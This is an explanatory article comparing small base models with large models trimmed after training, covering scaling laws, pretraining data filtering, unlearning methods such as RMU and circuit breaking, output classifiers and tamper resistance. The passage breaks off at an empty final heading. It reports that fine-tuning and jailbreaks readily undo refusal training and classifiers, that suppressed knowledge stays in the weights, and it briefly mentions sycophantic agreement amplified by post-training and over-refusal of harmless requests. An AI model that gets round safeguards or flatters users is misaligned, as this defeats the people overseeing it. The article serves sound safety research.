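# Small base models versus large models trimmed after training: knowledge removal, inference cost and generalisation

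## What a base model is and what it means to trim one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. This produces the base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have gone through both stages.

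Web text contains material that developers don't want their product to pass on, and a model large enough to absorb all that text is expensive to run. Developers therefore trim the finished model by suppressing the unwanted material, shrinking the model, or both. They could also keep the material out from the start, or begin with a small model and cleaner text. How well each approach works depends on what a base model stores and how trimming changes it.

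### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary* for users of its Claude models.

The model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers the network uses to turn the tokens so far into a prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* describes them as adjustable knobs. Their values start out random, and training adjusts them. A "7B" model has seven billion parameters, which take up about 14 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each.

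For every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss measures how badly those predictions went. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A token with a predicted probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. A training algorithm changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of text, then moves on to the next batch. Each such update is a step. Many papers report perplexity, which is $e^L$: a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it faced eight equally likely tokens.

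Storing facts lowers a network's loss, even though the formula doesn't mention them. A network that has "Ouagadougou" stored in its parameters will get a lower loss on "The capital of Burkina Faso is" than one that hasn't, and the web contains many such sentences. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, compared the objective in 2024 to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet. He thought this wasteful and blamed it for the size of current models. Loss also falls predictably as developers add parameters and data (researchers call these regularities scaling laws), so developers have had an incentive to build large models.

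### From base model to assistant

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, use "base" only for a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token. Web pages typically make up a large share of the pretraining text, which also includes textbooks, academic papers, code and machine-written documents. Some developers finish with "mid-training" on a smaller, higher-quality selection, often mathematics or code.

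A base model is trained to continue text, and text doesn't always continue with a correct answer. Chan and colleagues give the example of a textbook that prints a wrong answer on purpose and then explains the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may answer a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong, which is a good continuation by the standard of its training. A base model's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the right one is missing from its weights.

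Post-training covers everything after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. Developers often begin with instruction tuning, which still trains the model to predict the next token but uses different data. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and special markers show where each part begins. Only the response tokens count towards the loss. Preference tuning then uses a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and trains the model to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. If the preferred response to a question about nerve agents is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. Both procedures are forms of fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on additional data and includes any later training by outsiders.

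The evidence suggests that this mostly does not remove knowledge from the model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where models store simple facts. They gave a model a true statement, that Paris is in France, and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer. Then they gave it a false statement, with Seattle in place of Paris, and swapped in the recorded states one at a time. If a swap moved the model's output from "false" towards "true", they inferred that the state at that layer and token position helped to encode the fact. They averaged the results over many such pairs to map which layers and token positions mattered most.

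For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the maps of the base and instruction-tuned versions correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven datasets. Du and colleagues also copied hidden states between the two versions. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned one, but copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training creates some new representations. The internal direction associated with refusing a request also differed between the versions.

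These maps are coarse, since Du and colleagues set the weaker half of the range to zero. The facts are also harmless ones about cities, numbers and Spanish words, which the models had not been trained to withhold. But *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports a similar result with exam questions. Post-training left the retrieval of answers "essentially untouched" and amplified the components that carry an opinion stated by the user. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how far tuned models depart from their base models in other respects, with some arguing that they behave in fundamentally different ways. For stored facts, the working assumption should be that an assistant that refuses to answer still has most of what its base model had.

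### Two meanings of trimming

"Trimming" can mean two largely unrelated operations. Content removal is any attempt to make a model lack or withhold chosen knowledge. Size reduction makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Developers often do both to the same model, so it is easy to assume that doing one also achieves the other.

Training a base model with seven billion parameters to refuse questions about chemistry changes the values of its parameters but not their number. The model still takes up 14 gigabytes and needs the same computation for each token. On the evidence above, it probably also retains much of its knowledge of chemistry.

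Cutting the same base model to half its size also removes facts, but nobody chooses which ones. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, measured this loss in models of 13 to 33 billion parameters. They deleted growing shares of the weights while keeping each layer's output as close as they could to the original. They tested fact recall with "closed-book" trivia questions, which have no supporting text in the prompt, and could delete about 30% of the weights before accuracy fell by more than 5% in relative terms. On a task that tested in-context learning, where the model works from facts or examples in the prompt, they could delete 60% for the same relative loss. A model cut to half its size falls between those two points, so it has lost a good part of its fact recall but little of its ability to use what the prompt contains. The exact percentages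 apply to 2023 models and to pruning methods without retraining, but Jin and colleagues saw the same disparity when they compared models trained separately at different sizes.

The loss is also uneven. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), which covers networks of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, finds that models lose rare answers first and keep common knowledge. *ACE-Compression* (2026) finds the same pattern, modest when developers store the weights at lower precision and stronger when they delete weights. This is a problem for anyone hoping that a smaller model would be safer, because chemistry that appears in every textbook would tend to survive trimming that removes obscure facts such as a minor poet's birthplace.

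### Four routes

A developer who wants a model without certain knowledge, or a cheaper model, or both, has four main options.

The usual approach is to suppress unwanted knowledge after pretraining. The developer pretrains a model on nearly everything, then applies either refusal training or unlearning, which is further training meant to erase the knowledge itself. The developer can wait to do this until someone notices a problem, and doesn't need to pretrain the model again.

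Developers can filter the corpus before pretraining, removing chosen documents or passages so that the model never trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to compare the results. A developer who finds out after pretraining that the filter missed a topic must either train again or suppress the knowledge in the trained model.

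Compression starts from a finished model and aims only to reduce the memory and computation needed for inference, so any change in what the model can recall is a side effect. Pruning deletes weights, quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, and distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large one.

The remaining route is to train a small model on cleaner data from the start, which cuts both size and content. Quanta Magazine notes that "small" has no agreed definition, though the recent models it describes have at most about 10 billion parameters. It quotes Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who credits their quality to "high-quality data instead of the messy stuff". Large models often generate that data, so this route often still depends on them and overlaps with distillation. The harder problem, which Karpathy named, is that demonstrations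 of thinking in web text are "entangled" with knowledge, so a developer can't simply keep one and discard the other. A small model can make up for missing facts by looking them up. *Co-LMLM* (2026) tests this with models of only 135 and 360 million parameters that draw facts from an external index.

### How to tell whether trimming worked

A developer who removes content from a model has to test it on both the forget domain, which is the knowledge the developer wants gone, and the retain domain, which is everything that should stay. The tests can measure loss on text from each domain or accuracy on questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option biology questions that serve as a safe proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing would score about 25%, so successful removal should lower a model's score to about that level while its scores on general tests hold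 steady.

Both kinds of measurement can mislead. Loss averages over all tokens, few of which depend on a rare fact. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark in which deleting only 25 to 30% of weights markedly damaged performance on knowledge-heavy tasks but hardly raised perplexity. Averages over questions have the same weakness, so *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) sorts facts into high, medium and low popularity and scores each group separately. The format of the question also matters, because a model that fails to give an answer may still contain the fact. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) shows pruned models that fail to produce an answer when asked directly but still pick it out of a list, although smaller Qwen models more often lost that ability too.

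Content removal therefore requires a third measurement, of how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. Researchers call this tamper resistance and count it in training steps or tokens of text. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo earlier safeguards, while their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the forbidden topic. Fine-tuning can eventually teach any model a topic that pretraining left out, so tamper resistance measures how much training an attack takes. It does not cover in-context learning, and the filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt.

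A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with seven billion parameters performs about 14 billion operations per token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so the number of operations depends on its active parameters, while the memory it needs depends on its total parameters. Quantisation reduces the resources each operation needs without changing the number of operations.

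Generalisation, performance on inputs or tasks unlike those in the training data, is the hardest of these to measure, because a corpus drawn from the whole web may already contain the test. One remedy is to invent tasks that stored facts can't help with. Jin and colleagues showed models pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a numerical rule, then asked for the output to a new input. They also gave models passages that contradicted well-known facts and checked whether the models followed the passages. Both tasks are narrow, though, and a model that passes them may still fail on an unfamiliar problem that takes many steps.

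### Open and closed weights

Tamper resistance matters only when people outside the developer can modify the model. The developer of a closed-weight model such as Claude keeps the parameters on its own servers, and users send and receive text. They can fine-tune the model only if the developer allows it. According to Anthropic's glossary, its API does not currently offer fine-tuning, but customers can ask about it. The developer can also monitor use and filter inputs and outputs, so it does not have to rely solely on refusals that fine-tuning could remove.

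An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a current example, and distinguishes open weights from open source, which means that the source code is public. Anyone who has the file can fine-tune it on any text, unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The only safeguards left are what the weights contain or leave out. This access also has benefits. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights widen access and help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. A user with a laptop can also prune or quantise the model to make it smaller, and the original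 developer may never test the result.

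## Why developers train large models on most of the web

Developers could avoid much of this trimming by training smaller models on more carefully chosen text. Leading developers mostly don't, largely because loss falls predictably as they add parameters and text. A developer with more money can therefore train a better model without deciding in advance what it should know.

### The scaling law

The best-known version of this relationship comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final losses:

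$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Hoffmann and colleagues published $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by 18%.

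Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations: two per parameter for each token to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. A developer with a fixed budget $C$ has to trade parameters against tokens. The best split is the point where 1% more of either would lower the loss by the same amount, which is where

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

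Hoffmann and colleagues also compared the losses of models of different sizes at the same training budget, which let them find the best split between model size and amount of text without the formula. This gave the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with one billion parameters should get about 20 billion tokens, and one with a trillion about 21 trillion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had favoured size much more heavily, recommending that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text.

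To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

### Corrections to the fit

The published constants were wrong, but the rule still holds. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit even worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had already fitted the formula to C4, a different collection of web text, assuming that the two exponents are equal.

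| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 20 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 0.353 | about 20 |

With the Chinchilla paper's original constants, the formula gives the model a penalty of 0.08 for limited size and 0.16 for limited text, which implies that a smaller model trained on more text would have performed better for the same compute. The formula's optimum is therefore 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the rule in the same paper. The corrected constants make both penalties about 0.08, which puts Chinchilla close to the best split between size and text.

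The original paper's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later found an interval more than forty times wider than the published one, but confirmed that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

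It's less clear that the rule holds for today's much larger training runs. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the original data well but predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates to larger budgets. *Skaling* (2026) estimates that the best ratio falls as the budget grows. At $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, ten times the largest budget in its data, it estimates 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 380 from the Chinchilla formula.

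### What the law does and doesn't justify

The rule also omits the cost of running the model, which most developers have to consider. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. A company that serves a model to millions of people pays for every token it generates, so it may prefer to train a smaller one on more text than the rule recommends. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) trained a model with 150 million parameters on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling, though ever more slowly. The scaling law therefore supports using a lot of text more strongly than it supports building a very large model.

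It is also not a reason to keep any particular topic, because $D$ counts tokens regardless of what they are about. One of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. With the corrected constants, training Chinchilla on 1% less text would raise its average loss by about 0.0003. The loss on the removed topic could rise much more, but that is what the developer wants.

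The quality of the text may affect the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bi and colleagues that better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter, which means a larger model for a given training budget. A developer who cares mainly about running costs can still choose a smaller model and accept a somewhat higher loss.

### Why larger models learn more from each token

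More text can't fully make up for a model's small size. Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* reports that the smallest possible model needs almost 100 times as much as a very large one. Small models also can't reach some losses at all. On the corrected formula, the loss of a model with one billion parameters would level off at about 2.17 even with unlimited text, while Chinchilla reaches 1.97.

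Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, argue that rare and complex tasks make up this gap. They began with a simplified model in which 32 tasks compete for a limited number of features, the internal quantities a network uses to make its predictions. They gave feature $j$ of task $k$ a utility of

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the data that task $k$ makes up and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. A network with room for $N$ features ends up with the $N$ that have the highest utility. A feature worth 10 units in a task that makes up 0.1% of the data has a utility of 0.01. It loses its place to a feature worth only 0.2 units in a task that makes up 10%, which has a utility of 0.02.

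Small networks started to learn the rare tasks. Each rare example moved the parameters towards solving its task, but the common examples that followed moved them back. A larger network has enough room to solve the common tasks almost completely. Those tasks then produce only weak updates, so what the network learns from one rare example lasts until the next.

Huang and colleagues looked for the same effect in real language models. They pretrained models from the open research family OLMo, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, and mixed in artificial tasks. One task was to learn an arbitrary ordering of 100 tokens from examples that each compared two of them. At the lowest frequency, an example appeared once in every ten batches. Larger models could learn the task from much rarer examples, and they also got held-out pairs right, so they had learned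 the ordering and not just the examples. Models learned less when the same number of examples came in clumps separated by long gaps, as one would expect if forgetting is the problem.

Huang and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks and did not test overtrained models, which matter most for this comparison. An earlier paper, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 12 tasks and found that those with equal loss did equally well, whatever their size. All the models scored near chance on four of the tasks, so their agreement there means little. The two findings are compatible if size helps mainly by letting a model reach a lower loss.

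Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a rare task may be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model. But this requires knowing which rare tasks matter, and a developer who wants a general assistant usually doesn't know. Training a large model on most of the web is one way to cover tasks that nobody has listed.

### Entangled thinking and facts

Karpathy's 2024 argument for large models, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, starts from the fact that thinking and knowledge are entangled in web text. For example, an online discussion of why a bridge collapsed may contain careful inference from evidence, but it also contains the name of the bridge, the date and the grade of steel. A filter that deleted the facts would also remove most of the inference.

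Karpathy's solution was to have models rewrite the text. A model must be large to learn enough from the messy original to separate the thinking from the incidental facts. It can then produce cleaner synthetic text to train its successor, which produces better text still. Karpathy called this a "staircase of improvement" and concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller". He expected that even a model as small as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would eventually be strong by the standards of 2024. It might do slightly worse on MMLU, because it "won't remember all of its chemistry perfectly". He later called this kind of model a cognitive core.

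Part of the staircase now exists. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic training data for Astra. This is evidence that models are improving the data, but not that they are getting smaller, since Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed.

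If this argument is right, somebody had to train large models on messy text before anyone could train good small ones. Those large models now exist, and some have open weights, so a developer starting today could use one to rewrite a corpus without training another. The argument is therefore a good explanation of why developers have trained large models on messy text, but a weaker reason for every developer to continue.

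Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation can help a model learn general patterns, which is also in some tension with Karpathy's view that memorising the web is wasteful. A model that retains rare examples for longer has more chance to learn what they have in common. A rewritten corpus could make this unnecessary by repeating the useful patterns more often, if the model that rewrote it had learned them.

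### Practical reasons

Pretraining is expensive enough that developers want one run to serve many purposes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of these two open-weight models took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, or about 240 years on a single chip. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. Developers can also use a broad base model as the starting point for narrower ones.

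Customers who use the same weights may need different knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it offered the same weights, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to vetted defenders of critical software. Fable 5 has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If Anthropic had kept knowledge of software vulnerabilities out of pretraining, it would have needed a second model for the defenders.

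Some rules also depend on who is asking, so developers can't enforce them by filtering the training text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company used post-training to make Astra apply stricter limits for users under 18. OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk.

Developers often can't foresee which knowledge will become dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and weapons-related information as things the company filtered out, but not cyberattacks. Two years later, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of capability in cybersecurity. Adding cyberattacks to the list in 2024 might not have helped much, since finding security flaws draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

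Post-training also lets a developer fix a safeguard that is too weak or that makes the model refuse harmless questions, without another pretraining run. This advantage largely disappears once the weights are public.

The effort of labelling the corpus is a less convincing reason. OpenAI's training summary puts Astra's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need over 60,000 years to read it all. Developers instead use classifiers, small models that sort documents automatically. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the computation of training it on that text, so a classifier with 1% of the main model's parameters could process the whole corpus using about 0.3% of the main model's training compute. Experts still have to decide what counts as dangerous and check the classifier's mistakes, which is probably the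 harder part.

Stella Biderman heads the nonprofit research lab EleutherAI and worked with O'Brien and colleagues on their filtering experiments. She told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that it was important to her to repeatedly disprove the idea that developers can't know what is in their data.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they remove

Developers who train on "most of the web" already select their text heavily. Hoffmann and colleagues took 45% of Chinchilla's training text from one collection of web pages and 30% from books. They went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used only about a fifth of the news collection. Crawlers, the programs that gather web pages, also leave things out. OpenAI says its crawler follows site owners' instructions not to use their pages for training and doesn't circumvent paywalls. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary*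 (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes similar limits for the company's own crawler. Both companies then filter what they have gathered.

OpenAI has been most specific about dangerous knowledge for gpt-oss, whose users can remove safeguards added later. In August 2025 it said that it had filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information. According to the GPT-4o card, OpenAI also filtered with its Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, and with other safety classifiers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half, which means the gpt-oss model still saw a good deal of biology, but less often.

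OpenAI has disclosed less about Astra, its newer flagship. The system card has one sentence on filtering, which names only personal information as a target. In its safety overview, OpenAI credits better alignment partly to "the composition of our pre-training data" but doesn't describe what changed. The longer EU training summary lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with a list of known illegal ones, as possible ways of removing illegal content. It also covers filtering for quality and safety, and excluding some websites known for piracy. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it still uses the weapons filter from GPT-4o.

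Anthropic is even vaguer, reporting only "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and using the same words for the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5. Deduplication removes repeated documents, but classification could mean anything from detecting spam to detecting instructions for making nerve agents. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that model's system card, attributes the model's weaker performance on cyberattacks and biological threats partly to "avoiding relevant training". That could mean leaving documents out of pretraining or leaving tasks out of post-training.

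In these descriptions, neither company says how much text it removed, how confident a classifier must be to reject a document, or how often it rejects harmless ones, and neither compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Biderman blamed competition and worries about copyright for this secrecy, and said of filtering on the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." An outsider who sees Astra refuse a question about pathogens can't tell whether it lacks the answer or is withholding it.

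Anthropic's precautions suggest that its filtering leaves a lot of knowledge in place. The company deployed Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5, and treated it as having reached a defined level of capability in those fields. It also put extra biology safeguards on Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, and would have had little reason to do so if those weights contained no hazardous biology knowledge.

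## Suppressing content after training

Refusal training and external filters are only meant to keep dangerous answers from users, and they leave the knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to erase that knowledge, but retraining experiments suggest that most of it stays in the weights.

### Refusal training

Refusal training is ordinary post-training with a particular choice of examples. The developer collects requests that the model should decline, writes or generates a refusal for each, and trains the model to produce it. The examples also need to include helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse any request containing the word "kill".

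Many developers follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network learns to predict their preferences as a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The developer then adjusts the assistant $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. The second term stops the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It also means that the best solution is a small change in behaviour that earns a high score. Neither term gives the model any reason to lose the knowledge behind a refused answer.

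In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) describe refusal training as steering a model towards particular outputs. They note that fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) easily undo it.

### Gradient ascent

Unlearning targets the knowledge itself. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. On text from the forget domain, the algorithm changes each parameter in the direction that raises the loss. This can ruin the rest of the model, a risk that *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen unlearning methods, calls "catastrophic degradation of general capability". Developers therefore usually train on text from the retain domain at the same time and minimise

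$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the retain domain. Researchers call this version gradient difference.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applied it to a 100-million-parameter model that they had pretrained on equal amounts of English and Korean. After 100 steps, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to more than 30, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to about 5.

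A loss of 30 is higher than a model that knew no Korean would produce. The model used the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 2, which has about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.5. The model had learned to avoid Korean, which is different from never having learned it. Lee and colleagues also tried a method called MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly across the vocabulary when it processes forget text. This brought the loss on Korean to 12.4, close to that of uniform guessing.

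Gradient difference is also hard to control when the forget and retain domains are close. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. At a rate of 0.000007, the model still got 83% of the multiplication and division problems right. At 0.000008, it got only 1.5% right, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 81.5%. At 0.00002, its accuracy on addition and subtraction fell to 18%.

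### Redirecting activations

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works on the network's hidden states, which papers on unlearning usually call activations. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio. The method minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left\|h(x_f) - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\right\|^2$$

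$h$ denotes the activations at one chosen layer during unlearning, and $h_0$ denotes the original model's activations at that layer. The developer picks a random direction $u$ before unlearning and keeps it fixed, and the large number $c$ sets how far to push along it. The first term pushes the activations for forget text $x_f$ towards this meaningless target, while the second keeps the activations for retain text $x_r$ close to their original values.

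Later layers then receive input that they were not trained to process. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in each token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that RMU works less well when applied to middle or later layers.

Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update three layers. For forget text they used the biology papers behind the benchmark's questions and passages about cyberattacks from the code-sharing site GitHub. They used Wikipedia articles as retain text. Scores on the hazardous questions fell close to chance level, while MMLU scores hardly changed:

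| Model | WMDP-Bio, before and after | WMDP-Cyber, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The MMLU averages don't show the damage to neighbouring subjects. RMU preserved general biology and computer science in Zephyr-7B but removed introductory virology and computer security, which are useful to medical students and network administrators. The choice of retain text may be partly responsible. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing text to protect these subjects, but found that unlearning worked better with unrelated text, because training on similar text tended to restore the removed knowledge. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure that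 the benefits would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses one term for forgetting and one for retaining. Its forget examples are harmful requests followed by answers that comply with them. The forget term is

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(h(x_f),\,h_0(x_f)\right)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the new activations point in the same direction as the old ones and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore pushes the activations away from their old direction without giving them a particular target. The retain term holds the activations in place for ordinary conversations and refusals the model already gives. If the method works, a model that begins a harmful answer stops and produces a refusal or gibberish instead.

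### Classifiers around the model

A developer who runs the model on its own servers can also leave the knowledge in the model and control access to it. An input classifier is a separate model that estimates the probability that a prompt is a request for something dangerous. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the main model. An output classifier scores the response as the main model generates it and can stop it partway, which helps when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer. Other classifiers use the main model's activations.

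The threshold is hard to set because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier blocks 90% of dangerous requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. A higher threshold would block fewer harmless requests but let more dangerous ones through.

Rathi and Radford point out that jailbreaks have bypassed even these defences, and that those jailbreaks took little effort to find. The defences also offer no protection once the model's weights are public.

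### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, suggest why fine-tuning often hides abilities without removing them. They trained small networks on tasks simple enough to trace. One network learned to count letters in a string from many examples asking for the number of a's and very few asking for the number of b's. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's, using strings that always contained one more b than a. The network could answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one.

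The network appears to have learned this. Jain and colleagues could still read the number of a's from its activations, and deleting 5 to 15 neurons, the network's individual units, restored its original ability. They call the small added transformation a wrapper. Larger fine-tuning updates sometimes changed the underlying ability as well, so the finding does not always hold, even in these small networks.

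Jain and colleagues also tested models that write short, simple stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They trained a control model the same way to write twists, but its pretraining text had contained none. Only one of their three suppression methods reduced twists to the control's initial rate of 12% of stories, so it gives the fairest comparison. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models suppressed with this method wrote twists in 44% and 56% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the suppressed models reached 81% and 69%, and the control 44%. The control caught up by 3,000 steps.

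Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so the individual figures are rough. The loss on stories with twists supports the same conclusion, because in the suppressed models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

### Whether the knowledge leaves the weights

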